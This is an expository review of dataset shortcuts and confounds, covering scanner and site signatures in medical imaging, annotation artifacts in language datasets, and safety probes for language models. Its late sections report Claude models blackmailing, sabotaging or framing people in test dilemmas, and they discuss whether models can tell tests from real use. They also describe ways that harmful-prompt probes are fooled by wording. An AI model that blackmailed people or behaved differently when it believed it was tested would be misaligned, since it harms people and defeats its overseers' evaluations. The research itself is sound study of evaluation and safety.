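Pretraining has not removed these signatures. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) summarises the later work. De Jong and colleagues tested ten pretrained tissue models and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre and that their errors were related to it. Kömen and colleagues extended the tests to 20 models and 34 centres, and found that processing the images beforehand did not remove the signatures.

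An external test set from a new hospital may still share a scanner with the training data. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, their protocol for testing software that reads prostate biopsies. They call test slides internal if the laboratory and scanner both supplied training data, partly external if only the scanner did, and fully external if neither did.

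### An untrained network as a control

A probe can find site information in an embedding whether the model learned it during pretraining or the scan already contained it. Rahbar (2026) separated these possibilities in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* by running the same probes on an encoder with random weights. The scans came from ABIDE-I and ABIDE-II, two collections of brain MRI scans from autism studies, with six hospitals or universities from each and no institution in both.

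Rahbar compared an encoder pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans with two others of the same design, one pretrained on CT scans and one untrained. The scores for site, sex and autism diagnosis are balanced accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With six sites, a score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of about 96%. The score for age is R². The table gives results for each encoder's last stage, averaged over repeated random splits.

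| Target | Brain-pretrained | CT-pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, ABIDE-I | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Site, ABIDE-II | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Best of age, sex and diagnosis, ABIDE-I | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Best of age, sex and diagnosis, ABIDE-II | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

A probe could identify the site as well from the untrained encoder's outputs as from those of the pretrained encoders. A network with random weights still computes fixed combinations of the brightness values in a scan. If two scanners consistently produce different brightness or contrast, those combinations also differ, and a probe can detect this. Untrained networks of two other designs gave similar results.

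A probe needs very little of the image to identify the site. Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 points and trained a probe on those 1,728 values without an encoder. It scored 0.95 for site, but only 0.33 for sex and 0.07 for age. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the embeddings hardly changed the site scores, so recorded differences between the people at each site explain little of the result. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved during the scan, could still contribute.

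Rahbar also tested whether pretraining helped with age, sex or diagnosis. On a single random split, the pretrained encoders seemed to beat the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons. Averaged over 50 splits, they did so in only one, and the untrained encoder was ahead by at least 0.05 in nine. With a few hundred scans, chance differences in a single split can look like a benefit of pretraining.

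A model can contain information about the scanner without its diagnoses depending on it, so a site probe alone cannot prove that dependence. The untrained encoder's embeddings reveal the site almost perfectly, even though it has never learned to diagnose anything and so cannot have learned to rely on the site for a diagnosis. The same caution applies to the network that recognised hospitals from chest X-rays.

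### Varying the link between device and disease

To show that a model relies on a recording condition, such as the hospital or scanner, researchers have to change how that condition is linked to the labels in the training data and check whether the predictions change. Zech and colleagues did this by varying the pneumonia rates in training data from two hospitals. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did it with two units of the same scanner model in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*.

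Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off when it absorbs the light. It can show how much blood is in the tissue and how much oxygen that blood carries. Bender and colleagues had calf images of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the legs. One of the two scanners had several broken sensors and ring-shaped noise. In the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early, which left streaks in the images.

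The researchers corrected these faults as well as they could. They filled in data for the broken sensors, realigned the early ones, filtered the noise and brought the skin to the same depth in every image. The two sets of images then looked much more alike, but a network could still tell the units apart with an AUC of 1.0. Given a patch of tissue only 3 mm wide, it reached an AUC of 0.98 with images at six wavelengths and 0.74 with an image at one.

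For the main experiment, they drew training sets of 96 people, always with 48 from each unit and 48 who had the disease. They varied only how many of the sick people came from each unit. If a came from the first and b from the second, the strength of the link is

φ = (a − b) / 48

At φ = 0, each unit supplied 24 sick people. At φ = 0.25, the first unit supplied 30 and the second 18. At φ = 1, every sick person came from the first unit and every healthy person from the second. The researchers trained new networks, starting from ImageNet weights, at nine values of φ from −1 to 1.

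All of them faced the same 64 test patients, 16 for each combination of unit and health status. From the results in these four groups, Bender and colleagues could calculate how a network would score under any link. If it detects a share s₁ of the sick people imaged on the first unit and s₂ of those on the second, then

sensitivity = (1 + φ)/2 · s₁ + (1 − φ)/2 · s₂

Suppose the network's sensitivity is 90% on scans from the first unit (s₁) and 50% on scans from the second (s₂). Its overall sensitivity is 70% if the test set has no link between unit and disease, 90% if all the sick people come from the first unit, and 50% if they all come from the second.

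Networks trained without a link between illness and unit scored about the same under every test condition. Those trained at φ = −0.5 did well when the test data had an equally strong or stronger link in the same direction, but their AUC fell steadily as the link weakened or reversed. They tended to classify people from one unit as sick and people from the other as healthy. This bias was already visible at a link strength of 0.25, with sick people split 30 to 18 between the units. At full strength, the networks' classifications depended entirely on the unit.

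As in Zech's experiment, the researchers set the link between unit and disease themselves, so the results show that networks trained with the link depended on information about the unit. In networks trained without a link, the early layers still contained more information about the unit than about the disease, but the networks hardly used it, as their final answers showed no notable difference between units.

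Diagnosing the disease, with an AUC of about 0.77, was much harder than recognising the unit, and Bender and colleagues suggest that this made the model more likely to rely on the shortcut. A weak link between unit and disease may do less harm when the disease is easier to see. The two units were different versions of the same machine, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

Using a single machine may not solve the problem, because sensors wear out, the membrane at the front of the probe changes, and engineers replace parts or update the software. As with the ovarian cancer samples, these changes can become linked to the diagnosis if a clinic images its patients and healthy volunteers at different times. Bender and colleagues consider this plausible for photoacoustic imaging but did not measure it.

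### File properties and duplicates in brain-tumour scans

Vangala and colleagues audited a collection of brain-tumour scans that combines several older datasets. Because of this mix, file properties alone could predict whether a scan showed a tumour, with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) traced 391 of the 400 tumour-free test images in a newer release to a single source dataset, which supplied few of the images with tumours.

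The best of the nine networks that Vangala and colleagues trained scored 0.989 on the same task, and ResNet-50, a standard choice, scored 0.967. They cannot have used the file properties, because they received only the pixels, resized to a fixed grid. But images from different sources also differ in sharpness, contrast and framing, and these differences remain in the pixels. The file-property probe measures how strongly source and label are linked, but not how much of a network's accuracy comes from that link.

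Besides the near-duplicates, the collection has scans of the same patients in both the training and test sets. One of its sources has 3,064 images from 233 people. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 test images to that source, and 192 of them came from patients who also had images in the training set. Removing the near-duplicates from the test set did not lower the networks' balanced accuracy. Heat maps for duplicated and other test images also looked alike, with 29% and 28% of the highlighted area's weight, respectively, outside the brain. So the networks had probably not memorised individual images to any great extent.

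Asare's result seems to contradict this. When Asare removed test images with a near-duplicate or a shared patient, the accuracy of six pretrained networks fell from about 95% to about 91%. One of them, EfficientNetV2-M, made 71 errors on the full test set of 1,600 images. Of these, 67 were on the 773 images that remained, so it was right on more than 99% of the removed images.

Patients who appear in both the training and test sets could explain this, but so could a change in the mix of image sources. Asare's filter removed 296 of the 305 test images traced to Figshare, the source with patient records, and all six networks were at least 98% accurate on that source. They were only 80 to 85% accurate on images from another source, SARTAJ, which has known labelling errors. The mix of tumour types may have changed too, which would affect Asare's plain accuracy more than the balanced accuracy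 that Vangala and colleagues used. A cleaner test would remove the matching images from the training set instead, so that the networks are tested on the same images whether or not they were trained on the duplicates.

Asare also tested whether the networks relied on the background around the brain. A probe trained on frozen encoders' features from images with the brain blanked out identified the tumour type, or the absence of a tumour, 84 to 89% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Some of this accuracy may come from the outline of the blank area, which shows the shape of the brain. After Asare retrained the whole networks on the task, blanking out the background lowered their accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, so they relied very little on the background.

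This does not rule out a shortcut inside the brain area, where brightness and sharpness also depend on the source. An external test is more informative, but it was difficult to find scans that were not already in the collection. Of the 5,941 scans in a separately published dataset described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, 72% were near-duplicates of images in the collection. On the remaining 1,675, the six networks' accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, although they had been within about one point of each other on the original test set. The least accurate was MedSigLIP-448, which was pretrained on medical images and had the highest validation accuracy. The most accurate was ViT-L/16, which was pretrained on everyday photographs.

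### Removing site information from embeddings

One way to remove site information from embeddings is to train a linear classifier to recognise the site, remove the combination of numbers that the classifier relies on, and repeat until little site information is left. When Rahbar applied this method to the last stage of the brain-pretrained encoder, the site score fell from 0.94 to 0.07, but predictions of sex and diagnosis at new sites did not improve significantly.

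Removing the site information did serious damage on a more detailed task. Rahbar trained a second network to outline brain structures from the encoder's output at all five stages. At new sites, its overlap with the reference outlines was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the site information at every stage reduced the overlap to 0.18, because the numbers that identified the site also carried information about the anatomy. Removing the same amount of information at random reduced it only to 0.83.

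Rahbar suggested that removal had not helped with sex and diagnosis because the embeddings contained little information about either to begin with. Luu and Tuchinov tested this explanation on the much easier task of recognising the MRI sequence, the scanner setting that determines, for example, whether fluid looks bright or dark. They used 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets and eight ways of turning a scan into numbers, including an untrained network and a simple list of image statistics.

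Probes trained and tested on the same dataset recognised the sequence with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.97. When Luu and Tuchinov trained a probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth, it lost most of this accuracy.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Naming the dataset | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | None | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
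| BrainFM | Brain MRI | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| SAM-Med3D | CT and MRI of many organs | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 3DINO | MRI, CT and PET of many organs | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

3DINO was the best at both identifying the dataset and recognising the sequence in a new dataset, so the presence of dataset information does not explain the failures. Luu and Tuchinov attribute them to differences between datasets in how the embeddings represent the sequence. For example, changing the sequence might raise the first number of the embedding in one dataset and the second number in another. The sequences would be easy to tell apart within each dataset, but a classifier trained on the first would fail on the second. Subtracting each dataset's average does not help, because it shifts all of that dataset's embeddings by the same amount without changing which number varies with the sequence.

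Accuracy on a new dataset was higher when its directions agreed with those of the training datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Some of this correlation is built in, because the measure of agreement uses the new dataset's labels. A version of the measure that used only the training datasets still ranked the encoders fairly well.

The disagreement also explains why removal fails. If each dataset represents the sequence in its own way, removing the numbers that identify the dataset also removes some that identify the sequence. Luu and Tuchinov tried four removal methods on all eight representations. None of the 32 combinations significantly improved recognition of the sequence in new datasets, and seven made it significantly worse. For sex, part of the problem was a simple shift between datasets, and aligning them raised the balanced accuracy of one representation, the list of image statistics,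 from 0.51 to 0.65.

Broad pretraining clearly helped in predicting the sequence, while pretraining on brain scans alone gave no significant advantage over random weights. Ordinary preprocessing mattered almost as much. Changing how Luu and Tuchinov scaled the brightness of the scans raised the score of another encoder, MedicalNet, from 0.44 to 0.60 on new datasets, and giving 3DINO the less favourable scaling lowered its score from 0.72 to 0.62. Broad pretraining helped much less with anatomy. In predicting a person's sex from a scan in a new dataset, 3DINO scored 0.65 and SAM-Med3D 0.69, compared with 0.64 for the untrained network.

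## Text datasets and safety tests of language models

The text in a dataset is usually written to instructions and often in a fixed format. The writer, the instructions and the format can all leave patterns in the text that predict the label, as weather or a scanner can in images. Many text datasets come from crowd workers, who are paid to write or label short examples online. Others come from language models, which are networks trained to predict and generate text.

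### Half of a sentence pair

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers used photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. The right answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it.

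In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran a text version of the object-removed test by training a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, without the premise. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% on familiar kinds of text and 52.3% on new kinds, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

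The workers often wrote contradictions by using "nobody", "no" or "never", or by saying that someone in the photo was asleep. They made neutral hypotheses longer by adding a reason or a purpose. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, which gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment. All the workers had the same instructions, so holding out some workers would not have exposed a habit they all shared.

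Gururangan and colleagues also tested three leading models that received both sentences. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the model used the same cues. In many of the remaining examples, the usual cues point to a wrong answer, so 72.7% may underestimate the model's accuracy on pairs without cues. Deleting the easy examples from the training data would not fix the problem, because if you delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

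Hypotheses written by language models contain their own cues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained a hypothesis-only classifier on examples from each of three language models. The classifiers did much better on examples from the other language models than on SNLI's human-written ones, so a test set from a second language model may share the first one's cues. New models can also still learn the cues in SNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again found "nobody", "no" and "never" among the top signs of contradiction.

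### Test questions from new writers

A few workers often write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, all of which recorded who wrote each example. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, with and without the writer's ID added to the text. They also tested BERT on examples by five writers who had supplied no training data, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They repeated this comparison for five groups of writers in each dataset.

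| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID | Change with new writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The worker's ID helped in all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The ID can help even when it does not predict the label by itself. MultiNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise, so P(y|c), the probability of each label given the worker, should be about the same for every worker. But if one worker writes contradictions with "not" and another swaps one animal for another, then P(x|y, c), the probability of the text given the label and the worker, differs, and the ID helps a model interpret the words. A condition-only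 baseline, which predicts the label from the ID alone, would miss this effect.

A model can also identify a text's writer from the text itself. When Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91. Its scores for MultiNLI's writers were below 0.5.

The OpenBookQA test sets were small, with about 44 to 131 questions each, but accuracy dropped sharply for all five groups of writers. To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. If the questions were just harder, this should have made little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on MultiNLI, where writers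 therefore seem to differ mostly in how hard their examples are. The researchers recommended a grouped split by writer.

### Harmful requests from other sources

Companies that offer language models often screen users' prompts for harmful requests. One method that takes little compute is to train a probe on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads the prompt. Developers usually take the harmful and harmless training prompts from separate public datasets.

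In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven language models. The harmless prompts came from the Alpaca dataset and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows some of the probes' accuracies on held-out prompts from the same sources and on three new datasets.

| Language model | Harmful training prompts | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
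|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

As with the COVID-19 X-rays, the source of a training prompt determined its label. The scores near zero mean only that the probe classified almost every prompt in an all-harmful dataset as harmless, not that it distinguished harmful from harmless prompts worse than guessing would. It may still have rated these prompts as more likely to be harmful than it rated harmless ones, in which case a different cut-off would have detected more of them.

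Wang and colleagues then tested whether the probes relied on wording. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on held-out prompts from the same sources, so the datasets were easy to tell apart without understanding the requests. In a more direct test, they had the language model GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes should have classified these cleaned prompts as harmless, but they did so for only 8 to 37% of them.

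Some of the cleaned prompts might still have seemed suspicious because of their content. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o reword them without changing what they asked. The probes then correctly classified between 83% and 100% as harmless, so the false alarms must have come largely from the phrasing. Individual words also triggered false alarms. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

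The probes failed to detect a distinction that the language models themselves could make. Three of the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in four datasets when the researchers asked them directly whether each prompt was harmful.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Training on more sources helps, but held-out scores still overstate generalisation. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering harmful requests and several kinds of attempt to manipulate a language model. Fomin merged two of the datasets, trained probes on all but one of the resulting 17, and tested them on the one left out. The table compares the AUC from this test with that from ordinary cross-validation.

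| Language model | Cross-validation | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a model Wang and colleagues also used, caught 90.8% of AdvBench's harmful prompts without having trained on any of them. Wang's two probes caught 41.7% and 15.2%. The classifiers differed slightly, but the most likely reason for the improvement is that Fomin's probe was trained on more sources. It still caught only 42.8% of HarmBench's harmful prompts.

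Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognised one of these datasets could label its prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified the dataset from Llama's activations with 89.1% accuracy. But dataset recognition cannot fully explain the drop in the probe's accuracy, which also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. A new dataset often contains a new kind of request as well as a new format, so a probe may fail on it without having learned any shortcut.

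Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts caused the gap, because disabling 14 features that seemed specific to particular datasets lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points out of 100. Seven standard methods of making a model less dependent on its sources did not close the gap. One of them, removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one held-out dataset, lowered it by 34.4 on another and slightly lowered it overall. Removing site information from brain-scan embeddings had similar side effects.

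### Exam questions and user chats

Some researchers use probes to find out whether a language model can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. They usually train the probe on benchmark questions, many of them multiple-choice, and on ordinary users' chats. A probe can separate the two by layout alone, so it may be detecting a prompt's format rather than its purpose.

Devbunova (2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts separately in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, using four groups of prompts. The first two were the usual ones, benchmark questions and chats of similar length. The third was users' chats that the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions, and the fourth was opening lines from a conversational benchmark. The table shows how often a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified the prompts in each group as tests.

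| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test | Chats | Chats rewritten as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified text by its format in both new groups. Rewriting chats in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was relying on the template rather than the style of language.

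In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Devbunova trained a probe on all four groups and tested it on a random fifth of the same groups, each of which had its own origin. The probe could have scored just as well by learning what lines from the conversational benchmark look like and how DeepSeek-V3 writes questions, so the results do not establish the paper's claim that it recovered a genuine signal of context. A test on two new groups, from other benchmarks and another rewriting model, would be more convincing.

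### Classifiers that transferred

Some probes have worked well on text very different from their training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as some requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes training examples, so the probes could not tell them apart by source. Its first examples relied on a few telltale words. The researchers then had it invent varied situations and write about each in different tones, lengths and languages, and removed examples that a word-counting classifier could label too easily.

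The best probes for detecting high-stakes conversations had a mean AUC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included medical notes and conversations about mental health. This is good evidence of transfer, but the test was easier than real use because the researchers had discarded ambiguous cases. GPT-4o had also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned its labelling criteria, though people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels. With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its AUC.

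In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used different kinds of data for training and testing from the start. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks to Gemini, Google's language model. Prompt length mattered because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which were expensive to train on. One common design raised too many false alarms. A new design did better on long prompts, but probes also needed varied training data to work well across a wide range of conditions. The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt, at a tiny fraction of the cost, and Google has deployed probes based on this work.

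The way a prompt ends also affects transfer. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added after each user's prompt a short instruction to classify the message, and used a probe to read the activations there. This raised the average AUC on held-out datasets by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, which already scored highly. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", with no mention of harm, worked nearly as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". David and Fomin therefore claim only that the instruction improves the probe's transfer, not that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

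Another approach is to show a classifier the same case in several formats. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented 1,000 safe and unsafe cases as single prompts, answers, longer conversations and logs of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools). Since a case keeps its label in every format, the format reveals little about the label. They used these examples to retrain a small safety classifier previously trained on prompts and answers. Its F1 score rose by an average of 45 points out of 100 on three new benchmarks and fell by only 0.35 points on ordinary prompts and answers. One of the new benchmarks consists of agent logs in an unfamiliar layout, so it tests transfer to a new layout but not to a wholly new kind of input. In the other two, the classifier must judge whether behaviour breaks a rule supplied with the case.

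### Training on situations like the test

Similar questions arise when developers train a language model to behave well and measure how often it misbehaves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them with fictional dilemmas. The model works by itself with access to software, and could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares how often an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in these tests after different kinds of extra training. Amounts of text are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

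| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values (about 30 million) | 3% |
| The same, with more examples (about 85 million) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million) | about 1% |

The advice examples were ordinary chats in which a user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test. The researchers also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of behaviour. In that audit, training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result.

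Training on documents also improved behaviour in situations the documents did not describe. Kutasov and colleagues used language models to write texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and stories about AIs that behave well. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of these texts and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training by trial and reward, and also appeared in a short version of the audit.

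This is the same evaluation problem as in the earlier cases. Once a model has trained on thousands of similar dilemmas, a misbehaviour rate of 1% is good evidence about other dilemmas of that type but weak evidence about anything else. The audit serves as an external test. Kutasov and colleagues add that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect, because it lowers the measured rate but does little about the wider problem.

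Anthropic's researchers deliberately aimed the training at the test's setting, whereas the difference in weather between the tank photographs was accidental. The model also had no link between condition and label to exploit, because the AI behaved well in all the training examples, and nobody has identified a cue that the model relied on. A simple shortcut, such as "behave well whenever the situation looks like this", should have brought the rate of bad behaviour in the test close to zero, but the plainest version of the training only reduced it from 22% to 15%.

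The advice examples and the similar dilemmas also differ in more than their distance from the test. Claude had rewritten every answer in the advice examples to fit the constitution more closely. Without that rewriting, training on advice left the rate at 19%, so the subject of the examples was not enough by itself. Rewriting the answers in the similar dilemmas in the same way would show how much of the difference in the audit came from the dilemmas' setting.

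When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety training consisted of chats without software tools, and the researchers think this largely explains why the models misbehaved in the test dilemmas. In one experiment, they added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to some of these chats but left the users' requests unchanged. The model's behaviour in the test dilemmas improved faster, even though the chats never required the tools.

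## How to collect, split and check data before deployment

Most of the faults in these cases are easy to prevent before collection starts and hard to fix afterwards. In the high-resolution ovarian data, for example, the laboratory ran every control before the first cancer sample, so no split or correction could separate the effects of cancer from those of run order. A team should therefore decide on the intended use first, then plan the collection and the split, and only then train and check a model. A team that inherits its data can still run the checks.

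### Define the intended use

The description "a model that ranks chest X-rays of adult inpatients at any hospital in the country over the next three years" is specific enough for a team to list what will vary: hospitals, scanners, technicians, seasons, software versions and the mix of patients. "A model that detects pneumonia" is too vague to test. For each item on the list, the team should note whether deployment will involve only conditions found in the training data, such as the same 50 cameras, or new conditions.

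The list also determines which cues count as shortcuts. The trees behind an animal are a useful cue if the model will only be used at the same permanent camera, but they are a shortcut if it will be used at new ones. Without the list, a team can't tell whether a low score at another hospital matters.

This is also the time to decide how accurate the model must be, and where. A model that is right 95% of the time at nine hospitals and 55% of the time at a tenth averages 91% across the ten, so the requirement should cover the worst site as well as the average.

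### Collect every label under every condition

For each example, the team should record the site, the device and its software version, the operator, the date and time, the position in the measurement order, and an anonymous code for the person. Recording these details during collection takes little effort, but they are hard to reconstruct later.

Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, trained a network to detect 15 conditions in 20,351 photographs of the retina from public collections and Russian clinics. They first split the photographs at random. To keep each patient's photographs together, they then had to infer which ones came from the same person. One program grouped near-identical images. Another traced the blood vessels, whose pattern is unique and stable, and grouped images that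 matched at 25 or more points. The mean AUC fell from 0.976 with the random split to 0.934 with the grouped one. The method can miss patients whose vessels are hard to see, for example behind a dense cataract. It also would not link a patient's left and right eyes, which have different vessels, so some patients probably still had photographs on both sides of the split.

Grouping by patient also doesn't remove any link between an image's source and its label. Judging by the counts that Vasilev and colleagues give, all the training images for three of the rare conditions came from one network of clinics. A model could narrow down the diagnosis by recognising that network's cameras. The researchers masked the edges of the images to hide logos and camera borders, but a camera can also affect colour and sharpness in the part left visible.

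The remedy is to collect examples of every label under every condition, ideally with the labels in the same proportions each time. In the tank example, that means photographing the wood with and without tanks on both cloudy and sunny days. In a medical study, every hospital should supply both patients and controls, and recruit them in similar ways. If the patients come from a specialist clinic and the controls are their husbands and wives, a model may still be able to predict the diagnosis from age and sex. Some combinations will be rare or unobtainable, and the team should put extra effort into those rather than collect more of the common ones.

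The team should then randomise the order of measurement, so that drift in an instrument affects all labels alike. A simple shuffle can leave small batches uneven. If a laboratory shuffles 50 patient and 50 control samples and runs them in batches of ten, about one batch in ten will contain at least eight of the same kind. It is safer to put five of each in every batch and shuffle the order within the batch. The people who handle the samples should not know which came from patients.

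### Choose the split

The test data should differ from the training data in the same ways as the data the model will meet in use.

| New in use | What to hold out | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| People, at the same sites | Whole people | The score does not apply to other sites |
| Sites | Whole sites | With few sites, the score is imprecise |
| Devices | All data from some devices | If each site has its own device, the two change together |
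| Dates | Everything after a cut-off date | The test period may be unusual |
| Regions | Blocks of land | Blocks that are too large make the score too low |

The strictest split is not always the best one, as the dispute over spatial cross-validation showed. For example, a hospital that will use a model only on its own new patients needs to hold out patients and later dates, but it does not need to hold out other hospitals.

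Groups can overlap. If some patients have visited two hospitals, holding out one hospital leaves some of its patients in the training data. The team can remove those patients from the training set, or keep both hospitals on the same side of the split. It must also split the data before calculating anything from them, and use only the training part to calculate the averages for rescaling measurements or filling gaps.

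### A gait test for Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease often slows people's walking and shortens their steps. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) asked whether gait measurements could identify people with the disease. They used a public dataset in which people walked at their own pace over a mat with pressure sensors. Software summarised each walk in 159 numbers, such as average speed and how much the steps varied. The study included 133 people at three sites.

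The first check is a table of conditions by label, which takes minutes and needs no model.

| Site | With Parkinson's | Mean age | Without Parkinson's | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JHOC | 49 | 66 | 0 | – |
| Bayview | 0 | – | 49 | 79 |
| VA-Seattle | 16 | 70 | 19 | 68 |

Two of the three sites each supplied people with only one diagnosis, so for 98 of the 133 people the site alone reveals the diagnosis. The table shows this only if the sites are recorded correctly. In an earlier analysis, which they discarded, Sifat and colleagues had mistakenly treated JHOC and Bayview as one site. That combined site would have looked perfectly balanced, with 49 people with Parkinson's and 49 without.

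### Compare the model with a condition-only baseline

Sifat and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum, on different sets of inputs. They used five-fold cross-validation, kept each person in a single fold and repeated the procedure 20 times. The last two rows of the table give 95% confidence intervals.

| Input and test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Site only, all sites | 0.955 |
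| Age and sex, all sites | 0.755 |
| Gait, all sites | 0.882 |
| Site, age and sex, all sites | 0.953 |
| Site, age, sex and gait, all sites | 0.950 |
| Gait, within VA-Seattle | 0.668 (0.477 to 0.836) |
| Gait, trained at JHOC and Bayview, tested at VA-Seattle | 0.576 (0.375 to 0.770) |

Using only the site's name, with no information about how a person walked, gave an AUC of 0.955. The gait model's lower AUC of 0.882 is therefore no evidence that it had detected the disease.

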